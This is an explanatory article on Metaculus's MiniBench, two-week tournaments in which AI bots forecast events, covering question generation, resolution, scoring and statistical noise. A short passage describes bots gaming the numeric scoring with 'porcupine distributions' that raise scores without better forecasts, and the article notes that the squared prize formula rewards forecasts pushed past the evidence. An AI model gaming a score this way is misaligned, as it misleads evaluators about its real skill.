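# Metaculus MiniBench: two-week forecasting tournaments for AI bots in 2025

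## What MiniBench is and why Metaculus added it

MiniBench is a series of two-week tournaments in which AI bots forecast future events. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run it since August 2025. Each round has about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Software writes the questions and records the answers. The rounds run one after another through the year, alongside a larger Metaculus tournament for bots that lasts four months and has $50,000 in prizes.

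Metaculus began with human forecasters. Its paper *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports that the platform has collected more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions over 12 years. Every question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Early in 2026, for example, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March, and how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. Forecasters answer the OpenAI question with a single probability and the Tesla question with probabilities spread over a range of numbers. Once the date has passed, someone checks the agreed source and records what happened. This step, called resolution, must happen before any forecast can be scored.

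A bot in these tournaments is a program that uses a language model to research a question and submits a forecast without human help. The simplest are the Metac Bots, which Metaculus runs itself. Metaculus says they search the internet, give what they find to a language model in a prompt of about 30 lines, ask for a forecast five times and submit a combination of the five. Competitors can build whatever they like on top of that, within limits Metaculus set for its first bot tournament. A person may start the program by hand each day, but the program must submit its own forecasts, with a comment giving its reasoning, and the maker's personal view of a question must not influence them.

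### Questions nobody can answer yet

The easy way to test a forecasting bot is to ask it about events that have already happened. Researchers call this back-testing, but the answers tend to leak. The outcome may be in the language model's training data. Choosing questions from after the training data ends does not fully solve this, because most bots also search the web, and a search engine that misdates an article can show the bot news from after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well either. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a paper, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that found a 52% gap in Brier score (a measure of the error in probability forecasts) when researchers asked models to pretend not to know an outcome.

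In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, announced a bot that it called superhuman, based on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The bot's error was slightly smaller than the human crowd's, 0.0934 against 0.0952, but only after a statistical correction that the center did not apply to the crowd. The researcher Danny Halawi then tested the bot informally on other questions and could not reproduce the result. Metaculus considers it plausible that misdated search results had revealed some of the answers to the bot.

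Live questions avoid this problem because the answer does not exist when the bot makes its forecast. Metaculus gave this as a reason for starting bot tournaments, since it is hard to train a model narrowly to beat a test whose outcomes are still unknown. In autumn 2024, Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* pointed out that new questions in every tournament also meant nobody could tune a bot to a fixed set. The research group Epoch AI likewise says that ForecastBench, a separate benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, carries no risk of contamination from training because the outcomes are unknown.

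That protection covers only leaked answers. If other people's forecasts on the same question are public, a bot that copies them will score extremely well, as Metaculus conceded, without any reasoning of its own. Metaculus therefore hid the human forecasts while bots were answering and favoured questions that other prediction sites did not carry.

Live questions have one more drawback, and a less fixable one. Somebody has to wait for the events to happen.

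### A year of quarterly tournaments

The first tournament opened on 8 July 2024, and three more followed, each covering a quarter and offering $30,000 in prizes. The first had over 300 questions, all yes-or-no. In the last quarter of 2024, 44 bots competed on 402 questions. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus counted 34 bot makers and 424 questions for the first quarter of 2025, when Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions. The fourth and last of these tournaments ran from April to June 2025, with 54 bot makers and 348 questions. By then Metaculus was releasing about 50 questions a week, one every two hours around the clock, and closing each before opening the next.

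The quarterly tournaments were mainly meant to measure bots against people, and a quarter's worth of questions was no more than enough for that. But they gave bot builders slow feedback. According to the dates in Metaculus's list of posts, it announced the prize winners of the April-to-June tournament on 14 August 2025 and published its full analysis on 26 October. Someone who had changed a prompt in April could wait four months for an official ranking and six for a full analysis of what had worked.

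Some questions resolved early, so makers could see some scores in the meantime and update their bots as they went. But a few early results can mislead. In Metaculus's survey of prize winners, one maker recalled seeing a new model do badly on multiple-choice questions after about two weeks and switching it off for that question type. After looking back at the leaderboard, the maker thought this had probably been a mistake. Another said that tuning the mix of models on early-resolving questions hadn't worked.

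The rules forbade bot makers to preview a bot's forecasts on open or upcoming questions and then adjust the bot, since that would bring human judgment back in. Makers could test on closed questions, though this risked leaking the answers to the bot. They could also compare a bot's forecasts with the Community Prediction, Metaculus's running summary of its human forecasters' views. The winner of the April-to-June tournament, a hobbyist who competes as Panshul42, did this with around 35 questions at a time. This method is quick, but it measures agreement with human forecasters, who can be wrong.

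In a comment on Metaculus's analysis of the last quarter of 2024, a reader noted that many competitors had done worse than the free template Metaculus gave everyone at the start. This suggested that people were making changes that seemed sensible but hurt the forecasts. The reader worried that competitors had no faster or cheaper way to test their bots first. Metaculus replied that it was working on something but didn't say what. It may have meant another tool, but MiniBench is the first thing it launched that fits the reader's description.

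### The new timetable

Metaculus published its plan for a second year of tournaments on 22 July 2025. Its *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) gave the dates on 14 August. A warm-up round of MiniBench would start on 18 August, and the first regular round would start on 1 September, together with the first of the new four-month seasonal tournaments. These replaced the quarterly tournament, which had ended in June, so MiniBench never ran alongside it.

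From 1 September a new round was due every second Monday. At that rhythm the round of 22 December 2025 was the ninth, and Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* suggested it to newcomers as practice for the next season, which opened on 5 January 2026 along with another round. In February 2026 Metaculus gave its AI forecasting work as a whole a new name, FutureEval, and MiniBench carried on under it. Metaculus (2026) promised rounds "without pause" into the summer, starting on 4 May and 18 May. (Those dates don't quite fit the fortnightly grid. There are seventeen weeks between 5 January and 4 May, so the calendar must have slipped by a week somewhere in the spring.)

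| | MiniBench round | Seasonal tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two weeks | about four months |
| Starts | every two weeks | January, May and September |
| Questions | about 60 | 300 to 500 |
| Prizes | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Number in a year | about 25 | 3 |

Metaculus put the combined prize money for the seasonal tournaments and MiniBench at $175,000 a year, up from $120,000 for the four quarterly tournaments. Three seasons at $50,000 each account for $150,000, and the remaining $25,000 covers 25 two-week rounds of MiniBench at $1,000 each, nearly a full year. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* advertised $58,000 for spring 2026, which equals one seasonal prize plus eight MiniBench rounds.

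MiniBench therefore gets a seventh of the money, although its eight rounds of 60 questions come to 480, about as many as a full season. The seasonal tournament pays between $100 and $167 per question, and MiniBench about $17. Bot makers get their MiniBench scores quickly but wait longer for prizes. Metaculus pays these together with the seasonal prizes, after the whole season has resolved and it has checked the winners, so a maker who did well in January 2026 could expect payment in June or July.

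### What Metaculus wanted from short rounds

Metaculus has stated its aims for MiniBench in nearly the same words since 2025. The first is fast feedback, which had become more pressing with the move to longer seasons. The fall 2025 season began on 1 September, its last questions were due to resolve around 20 January, and Metaculus expected final results in February. Nine rounds of MiniBench took place between the start of that season and the start of the next, so a bot maker could repeatedly make a change, enter a round and check the scores.

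How useful that is depends on what the maker is trying to find out. A handful of questions will expose a bot that crashes on one type of question or answers in millions when the question is in units. One prize winner in the April-to-June survey attributed their bot's biggest loss to this kind of unit error, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) mentions a maker who lost roughly $500 in prize money to a single bug on a rare question format. Metaculus recommends the rounds as a place to test for bugs. But 60 questions may well not reveal the effect of a reworded prompt that makes forecasts slightly better. Still, 54% of participants told Metaculus that they found MiniBench valuable for improving their bots.

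Metaculus also wanted to make it easier for newcomers to start. Setting up a bot already took only about 30 minutes with a template and a video, and Metaculus helps cover the cost of models and search with credits from AI companies. But joining a long tournament late put a bot at a disadvantage. It starts in the middle of the table with zero points and earns nothing on questions that have already closed, while the ranking goes by total score. In the April-to-June tournament of 2025, two late arrivals, goodheart_labs and slopcasting, had average scores good enough for the top five but finished 22nd and 24th. They may have been lucky on the few questions they answered, which is why Metaculus ranks by totals. MiniBench starts afresh every two weeks, so a newcomer never has to wait long to compete on equal terms.

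It is hard to tell whether this drew more people in. Metaculus counted 54 outside entrants in the main tournament in spring 2025 and 111 outside bots a year later. Over the same year, the tournament's prize rose from $30,000 to $50,000 and the models improved, and either change alone could explain the growth.

Metaculus's last aim was for MiniBench to show which language models forecast best "faster than once a quarter". It was still using that phrase in May 2026, when there had been no quarterly tournament for almost a year. Speed matters because a ranking that appears months after the forecasts may cover models that most bot makers have already replaced. For example, the Metac Bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o came 4th in the summer of 2024 and 82nd of 96 in the spring of 2025, with only minor changes to its prompt and news source, as competitors moved to newer models. Since February 2026, however,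 Metaculus has also run the major models on most of its open questions and ranked them on a leaderboard that updates as the questions resolve, so MiniBench matters less for comparing models than it did when it began.

### What it gave up

Metaculus warned that automation would make MiniBench "slightly noisier" than the main tournament, and presented the results as a point of reference. "Slightly" looks optimistic, because a MiniBench round has only about 60 questions, and Metaculus had found considerable statistical noise in its first bot tournament even among bots with more than 100 scored questions. Even if people carefully wrote every question, luck would still have a large effect on the results of a round that size.

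On its *MiniBench* page, Metaculus lists another drawback, a loss of "question quality (length, diversity, and quantity)". Each round has fewer questions than the main tournament, but a season of rounds has about as many. The loss of diversity is more serious because running more rounds does not fix it. Software can only generate questions whose answers it can look up afterwards, such as those about share prices and published statistics, and the events have to be over within days. A two-week round can't include an election three months away or a slow court case, so bots that are good at forecasting such events can only show it in the seasonal tournament.

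## Writing and resolving the questions by software

According to Metaculus, most of the questions in a MiniBench round appear within the first few days, which leaves time to resolve them before the two weeks end. Software writes all the MiniBench questions, whereas Metaculus staff writers with years of experience write FutureEval's other questions.

To enter, a maker registers a bot account on the Metaculus website and copies an access token, a kind of password for programs, into the bot's code. The bot downloads the open questions through Metaculus's programming interface and sends its forecasts back the same way. It has to handle yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric questions, including "discrete" numeric questions, which have a limited set of possible answers, such as a count. For a numeric question, the bot submits a curve of probabilities at 201 points along the range. In December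 2025 Metaculus announced that no single step on the curve could hold more than 20% of the probability, down from 59%, to match the limit for human forecasters. A bot that is certain an interest rate won't move must therefore still spread its forecast over at least five steps.

Bots don't need to update their forecasts, but they do need to be working when the questions arrive. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers Spring 2026*, which presents answers to a Metaculus survey, includes the case of a maker who added an expensive model to a bot. The model used up the day's budget in about four questions, and every forecast after that silently fell back to 50%. In a MiniBench round, a day like that could ruin the bot's forecasts on a large share of the questions.

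### How a data series becomes a question

In December 2025 Metaculus gave four examples of the public data behind MiniBench questions: FRED, a free database of economic statistics run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis; Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term; share prices; and Metaculus's own pages. A question based on those pages could be about the level another question's Community Prediction will reach by a given date. Metaculus had already used FRED indicators in its first bot tournament in 2024.

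Metaculus gave no sample questions with its list. The closest published equivalents come from ForecastBench, whose software fills in fixed templates with data from FRED, Wikipedia, share prices and other sources. According to *ForecastBench* (2024), the software updates a bank of questions every night and releases a set every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples from the round of 28 September 2025, including whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later, and whether the Cleveland Fed's measure of 30-year expected inflation would rise over the following year. The template for shares, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reproduces, is simpler and covers whether a stock will close higher on the resolution date than on the day forecasts are due. A year-long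 question like the inflation one would be too slow for MiniBench, but a template like the one for shares works just as well over a week.

Here is how such a question might run in a MiniBench round. The company, the prices and the timings are all invented.

Northfield Foods closes at $40.00 on the Friday before the round. On Monday the software fills in its template to produce the question "Will Northfield close above $41.00 on Thursday of next week?" The share typically moves about 1.5% a day. Because ups and downs partly cancel, the typical move grows with the square root of the number of days, so over nine trading days it is 1.5% × √9 = 4.5%, or $1.80. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, the chance that it closes above $41.00 is about 29%.

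Forecasting closes on Tuesday evening, after the market has shut. By then the price has risen to $40.60, which raises the chance of a yes to about 40%. A bot that looks up Tuesday's price can answer 40%, while one that relies on a weekend news article will answer 29%. On Thursday of the second week, the software fetches the official closing price, $41.35, compares it with $41.00 and records a yes.

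To forecast the example question, a bot needs only an up-to-date number and a sensible estimate of how much it might move. Bots can get both wrong, and one bot maker in the spring 2026 survey attributed many of their bot's mistakes to missing the latest value or underestimating the variance.

Most of the organiser's work is in choosing the threshold and writing the detailed resolution rules. A threshold of $40.00 would have made the odds about even, and at $46.00 the chance of a yes would have been below one in a thousand. The template also has to cover a price of exactly $41.00, a day when the exchange is closed, and a share split. Questions based on other sources need different rules. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so the question must specify which version counts. Google Trends rescales its numbers to the period the user selects, so the question must specify the period. A numeric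 question about the closing price needs no threshold, but it still needs rules for exchange closures and share splits.

### What the entry rules prevent

The ban on a human in the loop stops people from submitting their own judgement as a bot's forecast. Under the 2024 rules, a bot could still use any publicly available forecast, including those on Metaculus and other platforms. The rule against tuning a bot to open or upcoming questions is easier to follow in MiniBench, because a maker can leave the bot unchanged during a round and update it before the next.

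Metaculus can't enforce these rules by looking at the forecasts alone, so it requires bot makers to share their code or a description of how the bot works, and to let a staff member inspect the code. Before announcing the winners of the April-to-June 2025 tournament, it checked their code and comments.

Each forecast must include a written rationale, which lets others see how a bot reasons without its maker having to publish the prompts. In 2024, a forecast without one didn't count. Metaculus hid the rationales until a question closed, which stopped slower bots from copying faster ones, and then made them public. *Programming Prescience* (2026), an interview study with 15 bot builders, notes that these comments give participants access to other bots' forecasts. A maker can learn a good deal from reading them when the next round draws on the same kinds of data.

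Each user may enter only one prize-eligible bot. Without this limit, someone could enter twenty slightly different bots and collect the prize for whichever got lucky. The wording seems to allow extra bots that can't win prizes, and these could be useful. One bot maker in the spring survey said they would run several bots in parallel next time, because they had changed their bot too quickly to tell real improvement from noise.

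### Fixed series or questions written by a model

Questions from a data series take little effort to write, and they resolve cleanly because the software only has to look up a number. But they are all rather alike. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* criticises ForecastBench for this, arguing that much of it measures performance on some very specific time series rather than general judgement.

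A bot may not need a language model for these questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) examined 36 FRED series from ForecastBench questions and found that 18 were essentially random walks, meaning that past movements don't help to predict the next one. Roughly eight had strong trends, and the rest fell in between. The paper suggests sorting the series by type, then answering 50% for the random walks and extending the trend for the persistent ones. A short statistical program could do that without reading any news. A high MiniBench rank may therefore be weak evidence of good judgement about world events, though the tournament can still show a maker whether a bot runs properly.

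The alternative is to have language models write the questions. Metaculus said in December 2025 that MiniBench would "eventually include LLM-generated questions". The most detailed evidence on how well this can work comes from a separate system built by the company FutureSearch. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how that system produced 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025.

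The system started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, plus a revenue forecast for each company in the S&P 500. A language model with web search drafted one to seven rough questions from each text, for a total of 14,073, and another model added exact rules for resolving them. Without the search, models proposed questions that sounded plausible but were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would launch in 2025 when its operators had moved it to 2026. Other models then graded every question for quality, ambiguity and whether software could resolve it, and the system kept only those with top marks on all three. About one question in nine remained after it removed duplicates.

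FutureSearch resolved the questions with three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 questions by hand. Three of the 100 should have been annulled, and the software had recorded the wrong result for four. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 96% of the questions are usable and that the software resolves about 95% correctly. These estimates are slightly worse than the raw counts because the calculation starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6% and 9.8%.

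The 96% figure also measures only whether a question can be resolved. Expert forecasters whom FutureSearch asked to rate 149 of the questions accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

Stronger models forecast the questions more accurately than weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, where lower is better. Always answering 29%, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main resolver, so if it misread a question the same way in both roles, it would get credit for a wrong answer. This probably didn't help it much, because the expert found only two wrong yes-or-no answers in 100.

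If MiniBench had the same error rate, a round of 60 questions would contain about three wrong results. FutureSearch's expert took 13 minutes to check each question by hand, so checking a whole round would take 13 hours. An organiser could instead check only the questions on which the resolvers disagree. These made up about 9% of questions in the FutureSearch study, which would mean about an hour of checking per round. This check would miss any mistake that all the resolvers made.

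MiniBench would also need questions that resolve much sooner than FutureSearch's. FutureSearch finished writing its questions on 2 October 2025 and asked for events that would be settled between 15 October and the end of December.

It is unclear whether MiniBench ever adopted model-written questions. Metaculus left out the list of data sources and the plan to use language models from its May 2026 announcement. It described question creation only as "fully automated", which could mean with or without language models. Its mid-2026 overview of the tournaments mentions only "auto-generated questions".

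### How questions go wrong

Even a carefully worded question can mislead a bot that doesn't know the platform's conventions. When Metaculus asks whether something will happen "before" a date, it means between the question's opening and that date, so an event before the opening doesn't count. One bot maker in the spring 2026 survey hadn't put this in the prompt, and the resulting miss hurt the bot's score almost twice as much as its next worst miss. Software that writes questions can prevent this error by stating the start date in each question.

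Sources can also stop publishing. All three of the questions that FutureSearch's expert would have annulled failed because the data was missing. In one case the US government shutdown had halted data collection, and in the other two the named source didn't publish the required figure. MiniBench was running during the same shutdown. FRED republishes many official US statistics, so any question that depended on a delayed release would have been at risk, while daily market prices were still published. A resolver therefore needs a way to answer "no data". FutureSearch's Gemini agents were bad at this. They tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source, and on their own they would have annulled nothing. The general competition rules give Metaculus the final say on every resolution (Metaculus, 2025), and it doesn't score annulled questions. If it corrects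 a result after announcing the winners, the prizes normally don't change.

Questions with near-certain answers are easier to catch. FutureSearch had a simple forecaster answer each question in advance and planned to drop any it gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, but found so few that it kept them. For a data series, the organiser can do the same check with the arithmetic from the Northfield example.

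Questions that look different but depend on the same event are harder to spot. If a round includes questions on whether 15 American shares will rise and the whole market falls, most of the answers will be no, and the 15 questions will measure a bot's skill little better than a few would. Something like this may have happened in the ForecastBench questions that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* examined. Only 33% of the share-price questions resolved yes, although the paper treats share prices as approximately random walks, which would put the expected figure near half. Questions written from the news can cluster too. Of FutureSearch's 1,499 questions, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, where a single agreement could settle many at once. A fairly simple remedy for share questions is to ask whether one company's stock will do better than another's, which largely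 cancels out market-wide movements.

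## Scoring a round and judging how much its leaderboard shows

A bot's score on a question depends on how much probability it gave to what actually happened, compared with the other bots. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* sets out the calculation. Take the natural logarithm of the bot's probability for the true outcome, subtract the average of that logarithm among all the other forecasters, and multiply by 100:

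peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − average ln *p* of the others)

The *spot* peer score uses only the forecast standing at one moment, which in the bot tournaments is when the question closes.

Suppose three bots give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92. The bot at 80% scores 100 × (−0.22 + 0.71) = +49, because the other two logarithms average −0.71. The bot at 60% scores +6 and the bot at 40% scores −55. The three scores always add up to zero, apart from rounding. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been −90, +14 and +75.

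Because the score is logarithmic, a bot gets its best average score by submitting its actual estimate. Overconfidence is penalized heavily. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 points if the bot is right and loses 230 if it is wrong. In the 2024 tournament, a Metaculus bot running on Anthropic's Claude gave "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, when the median bot gave it 62%. "Rockstar" won, and the bot scored −383. In a round of 60 questions, that one miss would lower a bot's average by more than six points.

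For numeric questions, the formula uses the height of the bot's probability curve at the true value rather than a probability, because the chance of any exact value on a continuous scale is zero. Metaculus lists a maximum of 408 points for these questions, which fits its limits on the curve only if the formula also halves the difference in logarithms. If so, a bot whose curve is twice as high as everyone else's at the true value earns about 35 points, while a bot that gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question twice the probability everyone else does earns 69.

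Some bot makers found a way to exploit the probability curves used for numeric questions. If only whole numbers are possible, as with the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, a bot can put all its probability on the whole numbers and none in between. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution". It raises the bot's score without improving the forecast, so Metaculus converts such questions to the discrete type, which scores the probability of the exact number. Software that writes numeric questions has to choose the right type without human review.

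Metaculus gives no separate scoring rule on its MiniBench page. Under its general rules, it ranks tournament entrants by peer score, and its other bot tournaments use spot peer scores, so MiniBench very probably uses them too.

### Why the total decides the rank

Metaculus ranks bots by total score, counting unanswered questions as zero, because a high average over a few questions may just be luck. In spring 2026, a bot called futuresearch ranked 41st, although its average was good enough for the top five, because it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

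If 51 questions are too few to trust an average, the 60 or so in a full MiniBench round are hardly better. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which compares makers' survey answers with their bots' scores, excludes bots with fewer than 100 scored questions for the same reason, and no bot could reach 100 in a single round.

Most MiniBench questions open in the first few days of a round, so a bot that joins at the end of the first week may have missed nearly all of them. A missed question counts as zero, which is the average score, so a weak bot that usually scores −10 would rank higher if it crashed and missed questions.

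Each bot's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of its total score, so prizes depend on the total even more strongly than ranks do. On Metaculus's leaderboard for one of the $30,000 tournaments, the third-placed bot scored 2,055 points and won $7,685, while the fifth-placed bot scored 1,738 and won $5,499. The third-placed bot's score was 18% higher, and its prize was 40% larger. Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50 and instead divides that money among the higher scorers. If this rule applies to MiniBench as written, at most 20 bots can win anything in a $1,000 round.

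### How much luck there is in 60 questions

Metaculus has not published a margin of error for a MiniBench round. The rough estimate here is based on a seasonal result and assumes that MiniBench scores vary about as much from question to question as seasonal scores do.

TomL2bot, made by a former Metaculus employee, came eighth in the April-to-June tournament of 2025. It averaged 9.53 points over about 345 questions. Metaculus gave that average a 95% interval of 5.15 to 13.91, or about 4.4 points either side. (If someone could repeat the tournament many times and calculate an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the bot's true average.) The width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so for 60 questions it would be:

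4.4 × √(345 ÷ 60) ≈ 10.5 points either side

An average of 9.53 over one round could therefore come from a true average anywhere from about −1 to 20. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either side would take about 265 questions, or four to five rounds.

Other results suggest this is the right order of magnitude. In spring 2026 the intervals for the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide, which scales to roughly 9.5 points either side for 60 questions. A 2024 comparison of Metaculus's Claude bot with professional human forecasters had a much wider interval, from −14 to 28, based on the equivalent of at most 47 independent questions.

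A margin of ten points is large compared with the differences between good bots. The top ten in spring 2026 had averages between 13.2 and 18.9, and Metaculus could not clearly separate them even after a whole season. If one bot really is 5 points per question better than another, and their scores vary independently, it will finish ahead in only about three rounds out of four.

The winner's score is especially misleading because it is the highest of many noisy scores. If 50 equally skilled bots entered a round, the luckiest would average about +12, close to the 13.2 that mmBot averaged over the whole spring season to finish ninth of 173.

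Related questions widen the margin further. For its 2024 tournament, Metaculus proposed a formula for weighting groups of logically related questions, under which three related questions count as 1.5 independent ones. If a round's 60 questions came in twenty groups of three, they would count as only 30 independent questions. The margin would grow from 10.5 to about 15 points either side (10.5 × √2), and reducing it to 5 would take almost nine rounds.

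Metaculus can reduce this problem by giving related questions less weight. When it tried this on part of the 2024 leaderboard, one bot fell from 18th to 36th although it had answered more than 100 questions. Another rose from 13th to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. In spring 2026, with about 200 questions in the test, weighting made almost no difference. The top ten bots stayed the same, and only two of them swapped places. Weighting therefore matters most in tournaments the size of MiniBench, if the software can identify which questions are related.

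The prize formula also works less well in short rounds. Metaculus describes it as essentially fair to honest forecasts when a tournament has enough independent questions. With few questions, squaring the total rewards large swings in score. Under the estimate above, for a bot whose true average is 5 points, luck would account for more than half of the expected squared total in a 60-question round, compared with about a sixth over 345 questions. A bot maker who cares only about the money could do slightly better by pushing forecasts further from the other bots' forecasts than the evidence supports.

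Running the old and new versions of a bot side by side is a better way to test a change than leaving the bot alone for four or five rounds, which gives up the fast feedback MiniBench is meant to provide. Both versions face the same questions, so much of the luck cancels out, though how much depends on how similar their forecasts are. If the two versions differed about as much as the human and bot teams did in spring 2026, 60 questions would measure the gap between them to within 5 points either side, which is too imprecise to detect a small improvement.

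### What zero means

A peer score depends on which other bots entered. In the three-bot example, replacing the bot at 40% with one at 90% would have changed the 60% forecast's score from +6 to −35. A maker whose bot drops from +8 to +3 between rounds can't tell from the score whether the bot got worse or the competitors were stronger. Metaculus's own bots affect the average too. They can't win prizes, but they made up 62 of the 173 entrants in spring 2026, and eleven of them used the same model, DeepSeek-R1.

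Metaculus also calculates an absolute score, called the baseline score, but this can fall when questions are more uncertain, even if the bots forecast equally well. It gives 0 for answering 50% on a yes-or-no question and 100 for being certain and right. Metaculus's best bot team scored 62 in the third quarter of 2024 and 29 in the fourth. Metaculus did not think the bots had got worse, because it had deliberately asked more questions with uncertain answers. Even a perfect forecaster scores zero on average when the true chance is 50%.

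Metaculus tracks progress over time with its model leaderboard, where every model gets the same simple prompt. It compares the models in pairs, so a model isn't penalised for joining late. Each pair gets a head-to-head score, which is a peer score with only two entrants, and Metaculus uses these to calculate one skill score per model. It sets the skill score of OpenAI's GPT-4o at zero and counts only forecasts from a model's first year, because models tend to forecast worse as their training data ages.

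In mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.5 led the models on Metaculus's leaderboard with 19.5, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.0 and GPT-5.1 with 16.1. The best human forecasters scored about 16 points higher than the best model. In May, Metaculus (2026) extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models with a basic prompt would catch up with them around June 2027. Bots with good scaffolding were already several points better, so they should catch up sooner.

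### Bots against the best humans

Metaculus also compares the best bots with the best human forecasters by paying ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their track records, to answer about 100 of the questions in a seasonal tournament. The Pros can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which are hidden from the bots.

Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast, usually the median, and does the same for the best bots. Since 2025 the bot team has had ten members, which Metaculus picks by their scores on questions the Pros didn't answer. Picking them by their scores on the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky on those questions. Readers of MiniBench leaderboards can likewise take the top bots from one round and check their scores in the next.

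The teams then get a head-to-head score. If the event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bot forecast ÷ Pro forecast), so a negative number means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
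| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

These numbers are easier to picture as probabilities. If every event in a series has a true chance of 50%, a perfect forecaster always answers 50%. A rival who answers 21% or 79% at random would average −20 against that forecaster, while one who answers 42% or 58% at random would average −1.25.

The April-to-June 2025 result is based on only 93 questions, but the gap was large enough to show that the Pros were ahead. There were too few questions to show a trend. Metaculus pointed out that the true gap could have been about −15 throughout the first four tournaments, even though the scores seem to get worse. The questions also changed, and the bots did particularly badly on the multiple-choice ones that Metaculus added in 2025.

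By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. On 99 shared questions the Pros were ahead by 1.25 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.247). They did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were bigger. Metaculus didn't call this a tie because the data are also compatible with a Pro lead of almost 5 points. It is much more certain that the gap narrowed, because the interval for spring 2026 doesn't overlap with the one from a year before. Differences in the questions might explain part of the narrowing.

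The interval is also less than half as wide as it was the year before, with almost the same number of questions. The two teams' forecasts had become more alike, so each question moved the score less. If MiniBench's bots also come to agree more, the margin of error will shrink, but so will the differences between their scores.

Individual bots trailed the Pros by more than the bot team did. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot on the shared questions, and only GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas finished above the tenth. A year earlier, all ten Pros had beaten every bot.

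Newer evidence from elsewhere points the same way. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, so the result may not hold for the questions Metaculus's staff write. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that humans took the first two places in a Metaculus Cup, a tournament mainly for people, and an AI from Preseen took third. The post called this a statistical dead heat. But the cup had only about fifty questions, fewer than a MiniBench round, which is too few to show either that humans and AI are equal or that one is ahead.

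### Where Metaculus puts short automated rounds

When Metaculus reviewed 11 of its analyses in May 2026, it used the Pro comparisons and the model leaderboard, not MiniBench, to judge whether AI forecasts as well as people. It discussed MiniBench in its advice to bot makers, where it recommended short, automatically generated questions as a quick way to test changes to a bot with little risk of leaked answers. It rated the evidence for this as moderate, one step below its strongest grade, and cited several prize winners who had found the rounds useful.

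Among bot makers in its spring 2026 survey, those who had used MiniBench results to design their bots scored about the same in the seasonal tournament as those who hadn't (a correlation of −0.07). But the comparison included only 37 makers, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.3, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Makers also chose whether to use MiniBench, and those who did may have been the ones whose bots needed the most work.

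## Which bots and models did well, and how makers used the rounds

Metaculus's published analyses don't include the winners or scores of the 2025 MiniBench rounds, so most evidence about which bots did well comes from the longer tournaments. But in *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* (2026), one bot maker compares their own bot with two Metac Bots in the round of 29 September 2025.

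All three ran on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and one of the Metac Bots had it set to a higher reasoning effort. The maker had spent $1,670 and about 35 hours fine-tuning theirs, which means training the model further, in this case on examples from 344 forecasting questions. Three teams, each with one program to search the web and another to forecast, worked on every question until their answers settled to within 2%. On the 35 questions that all three bots answered, the custom bot averaged 3.23 points, the ordinary Metac Bot 4.16 and the high-effort one 1.82. (These are baseline scores, not peer scores.)

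The expensive custom bot scored less than a point below the simple one over 35 questions, a gap too small to be evidence that either is better. The custom bot did better than the ordinary Metac Bot on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no questions, though only nine of the questions were numeric. Its maker concluded that the money would have been better spent on testing changes to the scaffolding. That may be right, but the bot differed from the Metac Bots in both training and scaffolding, so the effects of the two can't be separated using this round's results.

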